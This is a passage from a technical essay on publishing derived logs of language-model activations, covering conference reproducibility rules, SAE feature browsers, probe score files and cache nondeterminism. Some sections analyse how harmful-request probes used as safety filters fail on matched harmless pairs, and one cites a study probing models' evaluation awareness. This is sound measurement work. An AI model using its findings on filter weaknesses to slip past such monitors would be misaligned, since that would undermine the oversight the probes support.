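Some derived logs reveal information about the text without any attack. If a file lists each token's active SAE features with their labels, a label such as "medication names" shows what the text is about. The paragraphs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate to describe activations can reveal more. For example, some named the rabbit in a planned rhyme.

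Releasing a single score per text is much safer than releasing activations, because many texts could produce the same score. But someone who suspects that a particular message is in the dataset can compute its score with the published probe and look for that value in the file, and a match would support the guess. The score may also be sensitive in itself, for instance if it rates how harmful a request is and the file links it to a named user.

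### When privacy cannot justify withholding

Withholding activations does not protect privacy when the text is public and the model is open. Schwarz fitted the probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, two public collections of requests, and ran models such as Mistral 7B that anyone can download. An attacker who inverted those activations would recover requests that are already online. The same applies to the truth-probe release, which includes every sentence. A team in this position could still cite size, licence terms or the work of preparing the files.

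Readers need the activation files least when the text is public and the model is open, because they can rebuild the cache themselves. They usually can't when the text is private or the model is closed, so withholding activations hinders outside checking most in the cases where the reasons for withholding are strongest.

Even when a dataset is public, the model's full input may not be. Each activation depends on all the earlier tokens in the prompt, so a confidential instruction placed before a public question can be recovered too. The model's response needs a separate check, because activations saved while a model responds to a harmful request encode the response, which may contain working instructions that appear nowhere in the public dataset. A team could still publish the activations for the request and withhold those for the response.

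## What must authors release, and what do they release?

The large machine-learning conferences encourage authors to share code and data but don't require it, and they mostly let authors decide what to include in a release. A team can therefore withhold its activation files even if they are small and harmless.

### What the rules ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, requires a completed checklist with every submission. Its *Paper Checklist Guidelines* (2025) encourage authors to release code and data but allow them to answer "No". Reviewers can't reject a paper merely because it comes without code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. Authors must still give others some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results. If the model is closed, they may limit access, for instance to registered users, but other researchers should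 still have some way to check the findings.

Under the guidelines, authors should also explain how to obtain the raw, preprocessed, intermediate and generated data. An activation cache fits the description "intermediate data" well, but the guidelines don't define the term, so an author could reasonably comply by explaining how to run the model again. An author whose model is closed and whose text is private can't do this, and the guidelines don't make clear whether a file of scores would then count as a path to verification.

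ICML and ICLR, the two other large conferences, ask for less. In its 2025 paper template, ICML strongly encourages authors to publish software and data with the final version of an accepted paper "whenever appropriate". In its 2025 author guide, ICLR encourages a reproducibility statement, a paragraph that points readers to the relevant details in the paper and its supplements. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Under those criteria, missing activations count against a paper only if a reviewer finds the claims unconvincing without them.

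The Nature Portfolio journals are stricter. As a condition of publication, authors must make data, code and materials promptly available and tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit. Each paper also needs a data availability statement that explains how to get the "minimum dataset" needed to interpret, verify and extend the work. Whether this dataset includes activations depends on which of these purposes it must serve. In the truth-probe example, the scores would be enough to verify the result but not to extend it.

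The ACM's badges reward releases instead of requiring them. *Artifact Review and Badging*, in its 2020 version, describes three groups:

- Artifacts Available means that the authors have placed files in a permanent public archive. Nobody needs to have tested the files, and they don't have to be complete.
- Artifacts Evaluated means that reviewers have examined the files. The lower level, Functional, requires them to be documented, consistent, complete and runnable. The higher level, Reusable, requires files that others can easily build on.
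- Results Validated means that another team has obtained the main results, either partly with the authors' files (Reproduced) or without them (Replicated). The numbers must agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment.

Authors could earn the first badge with a derived log alone. For the Functional badge, they would also need working scripts and everything else relevant to the paper, although the ACM makes an exception for proprietary components. Authors who leave one out have to document how to get it and should supply a stand-in for proprietary data so that reviewers can see the analysis run. A study of a closed model could therefore qualify by including activations from an open model.

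None of these rules mentions activations.

### What three studies released in 2026

In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, Yang (2026) asked whether an action in a story, such as filling a container with red liquid, corresponds to one fixed transformation of a language model's activations. Yang fitted a map, made up of a matrix and an offset, for each action in Qwen3-4B, then tested the maps on containers left out of the fitting. At layer 28, the average error was 0.519 of the distance between the activations before and after the action, slightly above the passing limit of 0.50. Applying two maps in a row gave an error of 0.811.

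Yang released the numbers behind every figure that shows data, along with the code, the settings fixed before each run, the plotting scripts and the reports of independent audit programs. Yang did not release the raw activations, the model weights, the intermediate checkpoints or several gigabytes of fitted objects. The only reason given is that these files are large and readers can regenerate them from the recorded model names and settings. Yang included hashes of the missing files for comparison.

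Size is a weak reason for leaving out the activations from the main test. Yang used three datasets, each with 4,000 pairs of before-and-after vectors, and each vector has 2,560 numbers. At four bytes per number, the vectors for all four layers come to about 1 GB. A single fitted map takes 26 MB, so the fifteen maps behind the 0.519 would fit in 400 MB. The other experiments, which involved training new models and saving checkpoints, probably account for much more of the total, but Yang could have left those out and still published the activations from the main test.

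Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, studied models that run the same layers several times for each token. They reduced the precision of the KV cache and measured how this changed the models' predictions and their answers to school mathematics problems. Their release includes numerical records, checksums and a table with one row per response, showing whether the scoring program could find an answer in the text, whether the answer was right under each of two scoring rules, and why the model stopped writing.

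These indicators matter because the scoring rule changes one of the paper's comparisons. The strict rule accepts a number only after the phrase "The answer is", while the flexible rule takes the last number in the text. On 1,119 test problems, a format that stores each part of the cache at a different precision scored 3.31 percentage points below a simpler format of the same size under the strict rule, but only 0.18 points below it under the flexible one. If Lu and colleagues had published just one accuracy per format, readers would not have known that the gap depends on the scoring rule. Readers would need the generated text to try a third rule.

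Lu and colleagues also wrote a separate program that used only the released records to recompute all 11 pass-or-fail measures in their last batch of experiments. They caution that this check doesn't make up for runs that never finished, and that the records don't prove when the team settled on its criteria.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, looked for the neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B that respond to particular elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. (A neuron here is one of the numbers computed inside a layer's MLP.) For each element, Wilam took each neuron's average activation over prompts that use the element normally and subtracted its average over prompts where the same word appears in another role, for instance inside a comment. The study covered 188 elements, 147,456 neurons and 61 versions of the model, most of them saved during training.

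Wilam withheld most of the recorded data, already a reduced version of the activations, because it takes up 2,022 GB. The prompts contain about 33 million tokens, so saving every neuron at every token, at four bytes per number, would take around 20 TB for each version of the model. Wilam instead stored averages, which take up 27.6 GB per version, and kept values for individual prompts from only four versions. Reduced data can therefore also be too large to publish comfortably, although Gjølbye and colleagues put a larger archive, of about 3 TB, online.

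Readers get all 569,270 prompts, the recording program, and lists of the 5% of neurons that respond most to each element in each version of the model. They also get a 272 MB sample of the averages, covering the `for` loop in one version. With the lists, a reader can check how much the neurons for two elements overlap, but not whether the overlap would change with a 10% cutoff. Checking that would require recording the averages again, which is possible because OpenCoder's checkpoints are public.

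The most useful part of the release may be its manifest, which lists, for every number in the paper, the file and field that contain it and the script that rebuilds it. Wilam confirmed that each file existed before adding it to the paper's table of sources. That table also lists the two figures that have no script: a set of quoted prompts and a hand-drawn diagram.

Authors who study small open models need to release much less. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined attention heads that look back at the previous token, using nine training seeds for each of four Pythia model sizes. Trott released the code and data on GitHub and ran the models on a 2022 Mac laptop, so a reader who distrusts the released values can recompute the attention scores without special hardware.

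### Feature browsers

The largest public derived logs are websites for looking up SAE features. Neuronpedia, the best known, gives each feature its own page, which typically includes:

- text excerpts in which the feature is most active, with its value at each token;
- the activation density, meaning the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and a histogram of its values;
- the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely;
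- a short label based on the excerpts.

Researchers can download Neuronpedia's records in bulk. In 2025 it advertised more than four terabytes of "activations, explanations, and metadata", but the activations on a feature's page are that feature's coefficients, one per token, not the model's full activation vectors.

The excerpts are a biased sample by design. The software runs a large body of text through the model, ranks the passages by the feature's highest value in each, and keeps the top ones. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand will be active 10,000 times in a sample of ten million tokens. If its page shows 20 excerpts, each built around one of those tokens, readers see only the top 0.2%. A label such as "medication names" may fit all 20 excerpts even if the feature also responds weakly to many unrelated words. The histogram shows how common the weak responses are, but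 not which words caused them.

The choice of text matters as well. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in an early language model often seemed to share a clear theme within one dataset, but a second dataset could suggest a different theme for the same neuron. Sampling excerpts from the whole range of activation values is a partial remedy. The browser that Bricken and colleagues published with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) does this by showing examples from several bands of activation as well as the top.

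A feature's page also describes the result of a single training run, and another run may not find the same feature. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five of their ten models, the most important features were less stable than features picked at random. An average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

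Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In the middle layers they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, and each SAE reconstructs that direction from a different set of features. Leaving out the first token of each text cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7% without that token. Anyone who releases an SAE or a list of its features should therefore state the training seed and whether the training data included the first position. Delisle and Tan published their code and trained SAEs.

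### Open tools for studies of closed models

Anthropic often publishes findings about its closed Claude models together with tools that work on open ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the models that describe activations in prose. In 2025, Anthropic also released software for making attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another as a model produces an output. Lindsey and colleagues had used such graphs to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes. The public software supports open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

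Lindsey and colleagues published interactive graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5, which are derived logs. Readers can explore these graphs but can't make new ones for their own prompts without the model's weights. They can use the public tools to test whether the method works and whether another model also plans its rhymes. If Gemma didn't, that would be weak evidence about Claude, since the two models differ in size and training. Readers also can't use these tools to find a mistake in how Claude's activations were originally extracted.

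### What a usable release contains

The cases above suggest a minimum set of details that authors should publish with any derived log. Most take a few lines of text.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model revision | The exact checkpoint, including the training seed if several exist |
| Tokeniser | Its version and any special tokens added to the text |
| Layer and site | The place within the layer, and whether numbering starts at zero or one |
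| Token positions | The text and position that each vector or score came from |
| Precision | The number format used to run the model, and the one used to save the values |
| Software versions | The libraries and hardware used for each run |
| Seeds | The seed for every random step, and how the program uses it |
| Exclusions | Every text, token or run left out, and why |
| Scripts | The program and input file behind each figure and table |

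The model's name may not be enough to find a component again. Trott found that heads that attend to the previous token developed at similar times in different seeds of the same Pythia model, but their positions varied. Authors therefore need to give the seed when they describe a particular head in Pythia-160M.

A tokeniser can encode the same word as different tokens depending on the whitespace before it. In OpenCoder, an indented `for` and a `for` at the start of a line are different tokens. Wilam found that the neurons that responded most to each token overlapped by only 49%, although both begin the same kind of loop. Someone who rebuilt the prompts without the indentation would study a different set of neurons.

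Papers also number layers differently. Lu and colleagues start at one, unlike Lieberum and colleagues. Yang uses the label "h36" for a model with 36 layers, which implies that h1 is the output of the first layer.

If the order of the saved vectors isn't recorded, even the original team can make errors. Wilam's program saved its vectors in order of prompt length, but an early version of the analysis matched them to the prompts in the order of the original file. After Wilam corrected this, the typical share of an element's neurons that were sensitive to prompt length fell from 3.9% to 2.4%. An outsider with only the summary table could not have found the mistake.

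A seed needs an explanation of how the program uses it, because the same seed can produce different numbers if it is used differently. Huginn, one of the models that Lu and colleagues tested, normally starts from a random internal state, which they replaced with a state determined by the tokens in the text. In an early batch this state also depended on the padding around the text, but in later batches it depended only on the tokens up to the current position. A reader would need to know which version applied to each result.

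Exclusions can bias a result even if nobody chose them. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues planned to measure the effect of lower precision on 64 sequences but ran out of time after 26. The program processed the sequences in order of length, so those 26 were not representative of the full set. Lu and colleagues disclose this and warn that the comparison depends on it.

Software versions are easy to forget and sometimes impossible to recover. As a baseline, Wilam recorded two copies of OpenCoder with random, untrained weights, but didn't save the library versions. The same seed gives different weights under different versions, so nobody can rebuild those two models exactly. This has little effect on the paper's conclusions. Wilam measured how closely the results from two separately generated sets of prompts agreed, and the untrained models scored 0.710 and 0.717, compared with at least 0.981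 for every trained version. A new random model would probably give a similar baseline, but not the published numbers.

The scripts matter because a project usually produces several versions of the same analysis. Three of Wilam's programs write a table of results under the same file name, each with different numbers, and the paper identifies the one it used. Saving a quantity in the form the paper reports also helps. For one check, Wilam had saved the cosine similarity between two sets of results, but the paper reported a distance. Converting the saved cosines gave a median of 2.25 and put 7 of the 188 Python elements below a threshold of one, compared with 2.34 and 4 in the original analysis. Wilam could go back to the stored averages, which gave a median of 2.30 and the original count of 4, but readers have those averages for only one element.

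## What can a reader check from derived logs alone?

The averages missing from Wilam's release illustrate a rule that applies to every derived log: a reader can recompute a statistic only if it is a function of what the log contains. Let $A$ be the activations, $L(A)$ the log and $T(A)$ the statistic. The log is sufficient for $T$ if there is some calculation $g$ such that

$$T(A) = g(L(A)) \quad \text{for every possible } A$$

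If two sets of activations would give the same log but different values of $T$, the reader can't calculate $T$ from the log alone and needs more data.

### An example with six scores

Anyone with a probe's scores and the matching labels can check its AUROC and its error counts at a given threshold without seeing the activations. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests scores of 9, 8 and 4, and three harmless requests scores of 7, 3 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request (the exception is 4 against 7), so the AUROC is 8/9. With a threshold of 5, the probe has two hits (9 and 8), one miss (4) and one false alarm (7).

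If the authors publish only the counts at the threshold, a reader can't calculate the exact AUROC. The counts settle five of the nine combinations, four in the probe's favour and one against it. The other four depend on the order of the scores on each side of the threshold, which the counts don't give, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 4/9 to 8/9.

Other statistics need more than scores and labels. If each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, a natural measure is the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher. Suppose the harmful requests score 9, 8 and 4, and the harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2. The AUROC is 8/9 however the requests are paired. But the harmful request scores higher in all three pairs if they are 9 with 7, 8 with 3 and 4 with 2, and in only two if they are 9 with 2, 8 with 3 and 4 with 7. To compute this share, a reader needs a column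 in the log that identifies the pairs.

Sometimes the missing quantity is a property of the activation itself. A probe's score is often a projection of the activation $h$ onto a direction $u$ of length one. The cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them, is the projection divided by the activation's length:

$$\cos(u,h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A reader can't tell from projections alone whether harmful requests score higher only because their activation vectors are longer. A projection of 6 corresponds to a cosine of 0.6 if the vector's length is 10, but 0.1 if its length is 60. Adding each vector's length to the log would be enough to test this.

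### What *The Entanglement Wall* tested

The main scores in Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* are projections of this kind. The study tests whether a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests in general can also separate two requests on the same topic, such as a request for help with a harmful act and one for help moderating text about it.

For each of five models, Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means direction on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests. The threshold was the score that 95% of a separate set of harmful requests exceeded. Schwarz then applied the direction and threshold unchanged to Twin-70, a set of 70 matched pairs.

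The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on new requests from broad collections, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on Twin-70. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold caught all 70 harmful requests in Twin-70 but also blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The same threshold blocked none of 250 requests from XSTest, a public set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On Twin-70, 69 of the 70 harmless requests were also blocked for Mistral 7B, and 48 were blocked for Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of the five models.

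The Llama probe detected some of the difference within pairs, since the harmful request scored higher in 58 of the 70. But scores also vary between pairs, so no single threshold works well for all of them. Schwarz chose a new threshold on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Across the five models, this still misclassified 23% to 33% of the requests.

### Which claims the release supports

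Schwarz released scores for individual requests, some activations and a good deal of documentation, but withheld the matched requests because some contain sensitive instructions. A reader can check some of the study's claims more fully than others.

| What a reader may want to do | What this requires | Released? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute AUROC, pair ranking, hits, false alarms and their intervals | Scores, labels, pair identifiers, folds and thresholds | Yes |
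| Refit the additional probes trained on the broad collections | Feature arrays (one vector per request) | Yes |
| Refit the methods based on a separate reference collection | Activation caches, and a record of which request is which | No |
| Repeat the extraction for the matched requests | The text of the requests | No |
| Check the labels | The text, and preferably the review records | No |

A reader needs the score files even to check the AUROC, because Llama's 70 hits and 69 false alarms are compatible with any value from 0.01 to 1. The pair identifiers matter for both pair ranking and the confidence intervals. Schwarz drew pairs at random with replacement, always keeping both requests together, and recalculated each statistic 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The release records how the program generated its random draws, so a reader should get exactly the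 same interval.

A reader can check some of the printed numbers without any files. With 70 pairs, a pair-ranking score without ties has to be a multiple of 1/70, and the reported 0.829, 0.886 and 0.929 are 58/70, 62/70 and 65/70. This check is good for catching typing errors but can't detect much else.

Schwarz's privacy measures remove some information from the score files. In the main files, a request has a different identifier for each model, which makes it harder to link a score to a text. For example, Llama and Mistral 7B each let one harmless request through, and a reader can't tell from these files whether it was the same one. A separate archive for the additional probes does keep shared pair identifiers. Schwarz also assigned pairs to folds by hashing their original identifiers, which the release replaces. A reader can reuse the published folds but probably can't confirm that the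 stated rule produced them.

The feature arrays contain pooled activations, so they are more than a derived log. Readers can use them to refit three other classifiers that Schwarz trained on the same broad collections, or to try one of their own. The choice of classifier affects the result a lot. For Llama, logistic regression blocked only 5 of the 70 harmless requests but caught just 37 of the harmful ones. Schwarz acknowledges that the arrays carry some risk of reconstruction even without the text.

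The withheld caches matter most for the methods that did best, which Schwarz fitted on a reference collection of 3,008 other requests. One of them, whitened mean difference, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each group. For Llama, it caught 68 harmful requests and blocked 18 harmless ones, down from 69. Readers can confirm both counts from the saved scores, but not why the method did better, because the training requests, the prompt format and the way of combining tokens all changed along with the formula. To separate these causes, readers would need the caches so that they could change one factor at a time and refit. Schwarz also warns that the numbers may be optimistic, because the methods were chosen for this test partly on how well they had already ranked the matched pairs.

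Outsiders can check the labels least. Schwarz labelled every request by hand, and no second person relabelled the matched pairs. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, later judged all 900 requests in the study's four sets of pairs, and its answers matched 94.2% of the labels. Leaving out pairs with disagreements changed the AUROC by at most 0.023. The release marks these pairs, so readers can repeat the calculation, but they can't decide which label was right without the text. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the two requests in a pair to have the same form in only 72% of its assessments, so some probes may rely on differences in form.

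### Errors that leave a log consistent

Recomputing a statistic from a derived log tests only the steps that came after the log was written. A mistake in an earlier step can still produce a log whose numbers are all consistent with each other.

A score file can support a paper's reported result even if the activations came from the wrong layer or token position. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) changed a year in each of a set of biographies, then asked Qwen2.5-7B to split them into separate claims and correct any errors. Some claims copied the altered year and others restored the original. A probe trained on a different dataset told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.60 at layer 18, 0.91 at layer 19 and 0.63 at layer 20, so miscounting by one layer would have produced a very different result.

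Vectors from the last layer, 28, aren't on the same scale as those from earlier layers, because the software that Yen used records them after an additional rescaling step. Their average length was 273, compared with 393 one layer earlier, but these lengths can't be compared directly.

An error in the input text can have a similar effect. In a test on Mistral 7B, Yen's program added the start-of-text token twice, and the probe performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.534. Fixing the error changed both the AUROC and the layer the program selected.

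If the model is open, authors can let readers catch this kind of mistake by releasing only the fitted probe and the token ids and scores for a few harmless sentences. A reader can run the sentences through the model, apply the probe at each layer and see which layer gives the published scores.

Leakage between splits means that information about the test examples gets into the training data, which usually makes a probe look better than it is. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe had an AUROC close to 1.0 in a control that should have been uninformative, since it compared two models fine-tuned on random, unrelated data. The cause was duplicate activation vectors that appeared in both the training and test folds. Comparing the vectors bit by bit confirmed this, and keeping duplicates in the same fold removed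 the problem.

Leakage can also make a probe look worse. Yen's data contained two versions of each question with opposite labels, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe tended to give the test version the label of the training version. At layer 8, it was right 24% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Splitting by question raised this to 56%.

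A reader could find exact duplicates from each vector's hash and fold number, because identical vectors have identical hashes. But the two versions of Yen's questions have different vectors, so a reader would need to know which question each example came from. A table listing each example's question identifier and fold number would provide this.

A reader may be unable to detect mislabelled inputs from the scores alone. In a final check, Schwarz corrected one pair in which the harmful and harmless requests were swapped, and the score file looks equally plausible before and after the correction. In a set of 70 pairs, one such swap can change the AUROC by up to 0.028.

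Automatic labels can be much less reliable. Yen used a language model to flag claims that contradicted their source. The model flagged 13 claims under two ordinary instructions that did not invite corrections. Yen read them and describes only two as genuine, one under each instruction, although the paper's abstract gives the number as one. Most of the rest were sentence fragments.

Readers need at least some of the text to find such errors. If the text is too sensitive to publish, the authors could give one outside reviewer a random sample. If the reviewer found no errors in 60 pairs, the error rate in the full set would probably be below about 5%.

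A study can fit many more probes than its main results show. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes fitting 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and keeping the best one from each dataset. If the paper had not reported this, a reader could not have learned it from a log of the six kept probes.

The best of many probes can look good by chance. Yen scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions at each of 21 layers. At the layers with detailed results, the top 2.5% of random directions had AUROCs above roughly 0.9. Suppose a researcher tried one random direction at each layer and reported only the best result. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one direction reaching its layer's top 2.5% would be about 41%. Neighbouring layers are related, so the true chance is probably lower, but it would still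 be far above 2.5%.

The smallest useful addition is a table with one result for every probe the researchers tried, plus a list of excluded examples. For the 480 probes, this would take a few kilobytes. Readers must still trust the researchers to list everything, so a record made automatically during the work is better evidence.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) built a language-model auditor to look for flaws, including leakage and selective reporting, in papers written by automated research systems. The auditor classified 51% of cases correctly with only the paper, and 74% with the code and the log of the whole research process. Automated systems can record every step, but a human team may not have a comparable log to release.

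Someone could invent 140 scores with an AUROC of 0.701, and every recomputation would succeed. Real scores can also come from something other than activations. Schwarz trained two classifiers that used only the words or character sequences in a request, and they had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad collections. A list of their scores might be hard to distinguish from those of a good probe.

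If the model is open, the release that lets a reader detect a wrong layer would also let them detect invented scores, at least for the sentences it includes. Schwarz's release includes the fitted directions, and XSTest is public, so a reader can test the scores for those 250 requests by running the models. The reader has to take the scores for the withheld pairs on trust. If the model is closed, proving where the scores came from requires help from someone with access to it.

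### Auditing a result and testing another explanation

Schwarz's main result concerns particular probes at particular thresholds, so readers can audit it from the saved scores without seeing the requests. Someone deciding whether to use one of these probes as a filter may only need to know how many harmless requests it blocks. If the scores and labels are right, publishing the activations would not make that count more certain.

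The scores are much less useful for explaining the failure. The activations may not distinguish the harmful request from its harmless counterpart, or they may differ in a way that the probe's direction misses. A reader can't tell which from the scores, because they measure the activations only along that direction. Schwarz could test both explanations by training new classifiers on activations from some of the matched pairs. These classifiers had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, which is strong evidence for the second explanation.

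Classifiers trained on the text of the same pairs also did well, with AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.955. When Schwarz combined activations with text features, the activations added no measurable improvement. The new classifiers may therefore rely on differences in wording. An outsider would need both the activations and the text to test this with new controls for wording.

A reader can correctly recalculate a result from a log and still draw the wrong conclusion. In Yen's study, the layer 19 probe has an AUROC of 0.91, but the top 2.5% of random directions at that layer exceeded 0.92, so the probe isn't clearly better than an arbitrary direction. A reader with only the scores could confirm the probe's 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.95 and would reasonably conclude that the probe works. Comparing the probe with random directions requires the activations, because every claim must be scored again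 along each new direction. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, only layer 28 beat the random directions, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them.

The intermediate files from an earlier run were lost, and only reports of the results survived. Yen regenerated the main data, withdrew two earlier findings and left out several other measurements because no data remained to check them against. It took 7 to 12 minutes on one GPU to regenerate and label the claims and extract the activations for the altered biographies.

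## Does a rebuilt or compressed cache give the same result?

When a model's weights and the input text are public, readers can rebuild a withheld cache by running the model again. The new activations are rarely an exact copy, because computers round the numbers they add, but the differences are too small to affect most analyses. Training an SAE is an exception, because changing one stored value in a million by the smallest possible amount can make the SAE lose almost 30% of its features.

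### Why running the model again changes the numbers

A computer stores each activation with a limited number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a three-digit example in which 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose some precision, so the order of the additions can change the total. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

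During a forward pass, a GPU computes each number in a layer's output by multiplying thousands of pairs of numbers and adding the products, often in several groups at once. The kernel, the small program that does this, determines how the products are grouped.

Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that language model results vary because the groups finish in an unpredictable order. It argues that a typical forward pass has no step that depends on which group finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gives identical bits every time. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, recomputed part of a stored GPT-2 cache and also got identical bytes. An exact rebuild is possible if nothing about the setup changes.

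Batch size, the number of texts that the GPU processes together, is the easiest part of the setup to change by accident. With a small batch, a kernel may split each sum into more groups to use the whole GPU. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. The difference is extreme because the running sums can reach about a billion before the positive and negative terms cancel.

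*LLM-42* (2026) describes how batch sizes vary with incoming requests in programs that serve many users. Goodfire's Kimi K2 Thinking cache came from such a program, so an outsider would need both the text and a record of the batches to rebuild it exactly.

Different GPUs can also give different results. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Nvidia's software chooses different kernels for different generations of GPU, and the circuits that multiply matrices also round intermediate sums differently. Nvidia doesn't officially document these differences. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies kernel settings, such as block size, as another cause. A new library version can change these settings even if the researcher's code stays the same.

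The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. The 32-bit format (fp32) keeps about seven significant digits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, fp16 keeps about three and bf16 between two and three.

### How far the activations move

On ordinary text, most of these differences are tiny. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) computed vectors for 21 emotions in Llama 3.2 3B with two software libraries, TransformerLens and Hugging Face's transformers. The average cosine similarity between the two versions of each vector was 0.999998. The test covered only one layer of one model, and each vector was an average over several passages, so single activations may differ more.

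The number format used to run a model can affect its activations more than the format used to save them. When Yeung ran GPT-2 in bf16 instead of fp32, the activations changed by about 1% of their length. Rounding the finished fp32 activations to fp16 changed them by only 0.02%.

Mistakes in the setup usually change the result more than rounding does. When Yeung shifted one copy of a cache by a single token, its correlation with the original fell to between 0.15 and 0.38. The two libraries Jeong used also number their outputs differently. Layer 11 in TransformerLens is item 12 in the Hugging Face list, because that list starts with the input embedding. If a rebuilt vector differs from a published one by much more than 1%, the likely cause is a wrong layer, token position or tokeniser.

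Rounding matters more when the model writes the text itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that if two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. All the text after that token can then differ. Thinking Machines sent a model the same request 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the highest-scoring token. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post about the test, this produced 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

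Kernels that add in the same order for every batch size solve this problem. With these kernels, the model gave the same answer every time, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The thread also reports that they increased the running time of one test from 26 to 42 seconds. The kernels don't guarantee the same result on a different generation of GPU.

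Researchers who record activations during generation can avoid most of the problem by publishing the generated tokens, as Gjølbye and colleagues did. A reader can feed the finished text to the model. The rounding will still differ slightly, but every activation will correspond to the right token.

### Retraining an SAE on altered activations

Yeung measured how much small differences matter for SAEs. Yeung took a cache from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with 20 million tokens and about 15 billion fp32 values, made altered copies, and trained an SAE on each. Runs with the same seed started from the same weights and read the same tokens in the same order, so only the stored values differed.

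Each SAE had 12,288 features and allowed 32 to be active on any token, a design known as TopK. Yeung counted an original feature as kept if its activations on held-out text correlated above 0.9 with those of its best match in the retrained SAE. The count covered the 4,860 features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, because correlations for rarer features are unreliable.

Two controls make the percentages interpretable. Retraining on identical bytes with the same seed kept 100% of the features. This is the ceiling, so any loss in another run with that seed comes from the altered values. Retraining on the original cache with a new seed kept 23.0%. This is the seed floor, the agreement that remains after changing an arbitrary setting that would not be treated as important in most papers.

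| What changed | Size of the change, relative to the activations | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% |
| One value, by the smallest step fp32 allows | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.98% |
| One value in a million, by the smallest step | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 70.5% |
| Every value, by random noise | 10⁻⁷ | 66.0% |
| Every value, rounded to fp16 | 0.0002 | 60.6% |
| The model ran in bf16 | 0.01 | 51.2% |
| Every value, stored in standardised 4-bit form | 0.10 | about 38% |
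| The training seed only | 0 | 23.0% |
| Every value, stored in simple 4-bit form | 0.46 | 15.6% |

Rounding to fp16 is about a hundred million times larger than the one-in-a-million change, but it lowers the percentage of features kept by only ten points more. Even changing 77 values out of 15 billion reduced that percentage to 69.9%. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much a cache has changed, at least for small changes.

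A small change to the training data affects the finished SAE much more when it comes early in training. Yeung added noise of one part in ten million to a single batch. The finished SAE kept 64.7% of the features when that batch came first, and 99.9% when it came halfway through the 8,000 training steps. Early differences seem to send training towards a different set of features, while later ones arrive after most of the features have settled.

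Timing probably also explains why changing a single value did so little, since its only lasting effect seems to have begun at step 4,970. Yeung ran the timing experiment with one seed. The first batch also sets the starting value of the decoder's offset, so a change in that value may cause part of the early damage.

The same changes hardly affect an SAE whose weights are fixed. It computes each coefficient directly from the activation, so a small change in the activation usually changes the coefficient only slightly. The main exception is when features nearly tie for the last of the 32 places, where a tiny change can replace one active feature with another. With the fp16 cache, the original SAE's features had an average correlation of 0.99997 with their earlier values. During training, by contrast, each update depends on the one before it, so a small difference can grow over thousands of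 steps.

Most of the lost features had changed rather than disappeared. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the share of features kept after the one-in-a-million change from 70.5% to 89.8%, but it also raised the seed floor from 23.0% to 59.4%. A looser threshold raises agreement for every cache, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its threshold and the seed floor at that threshold.

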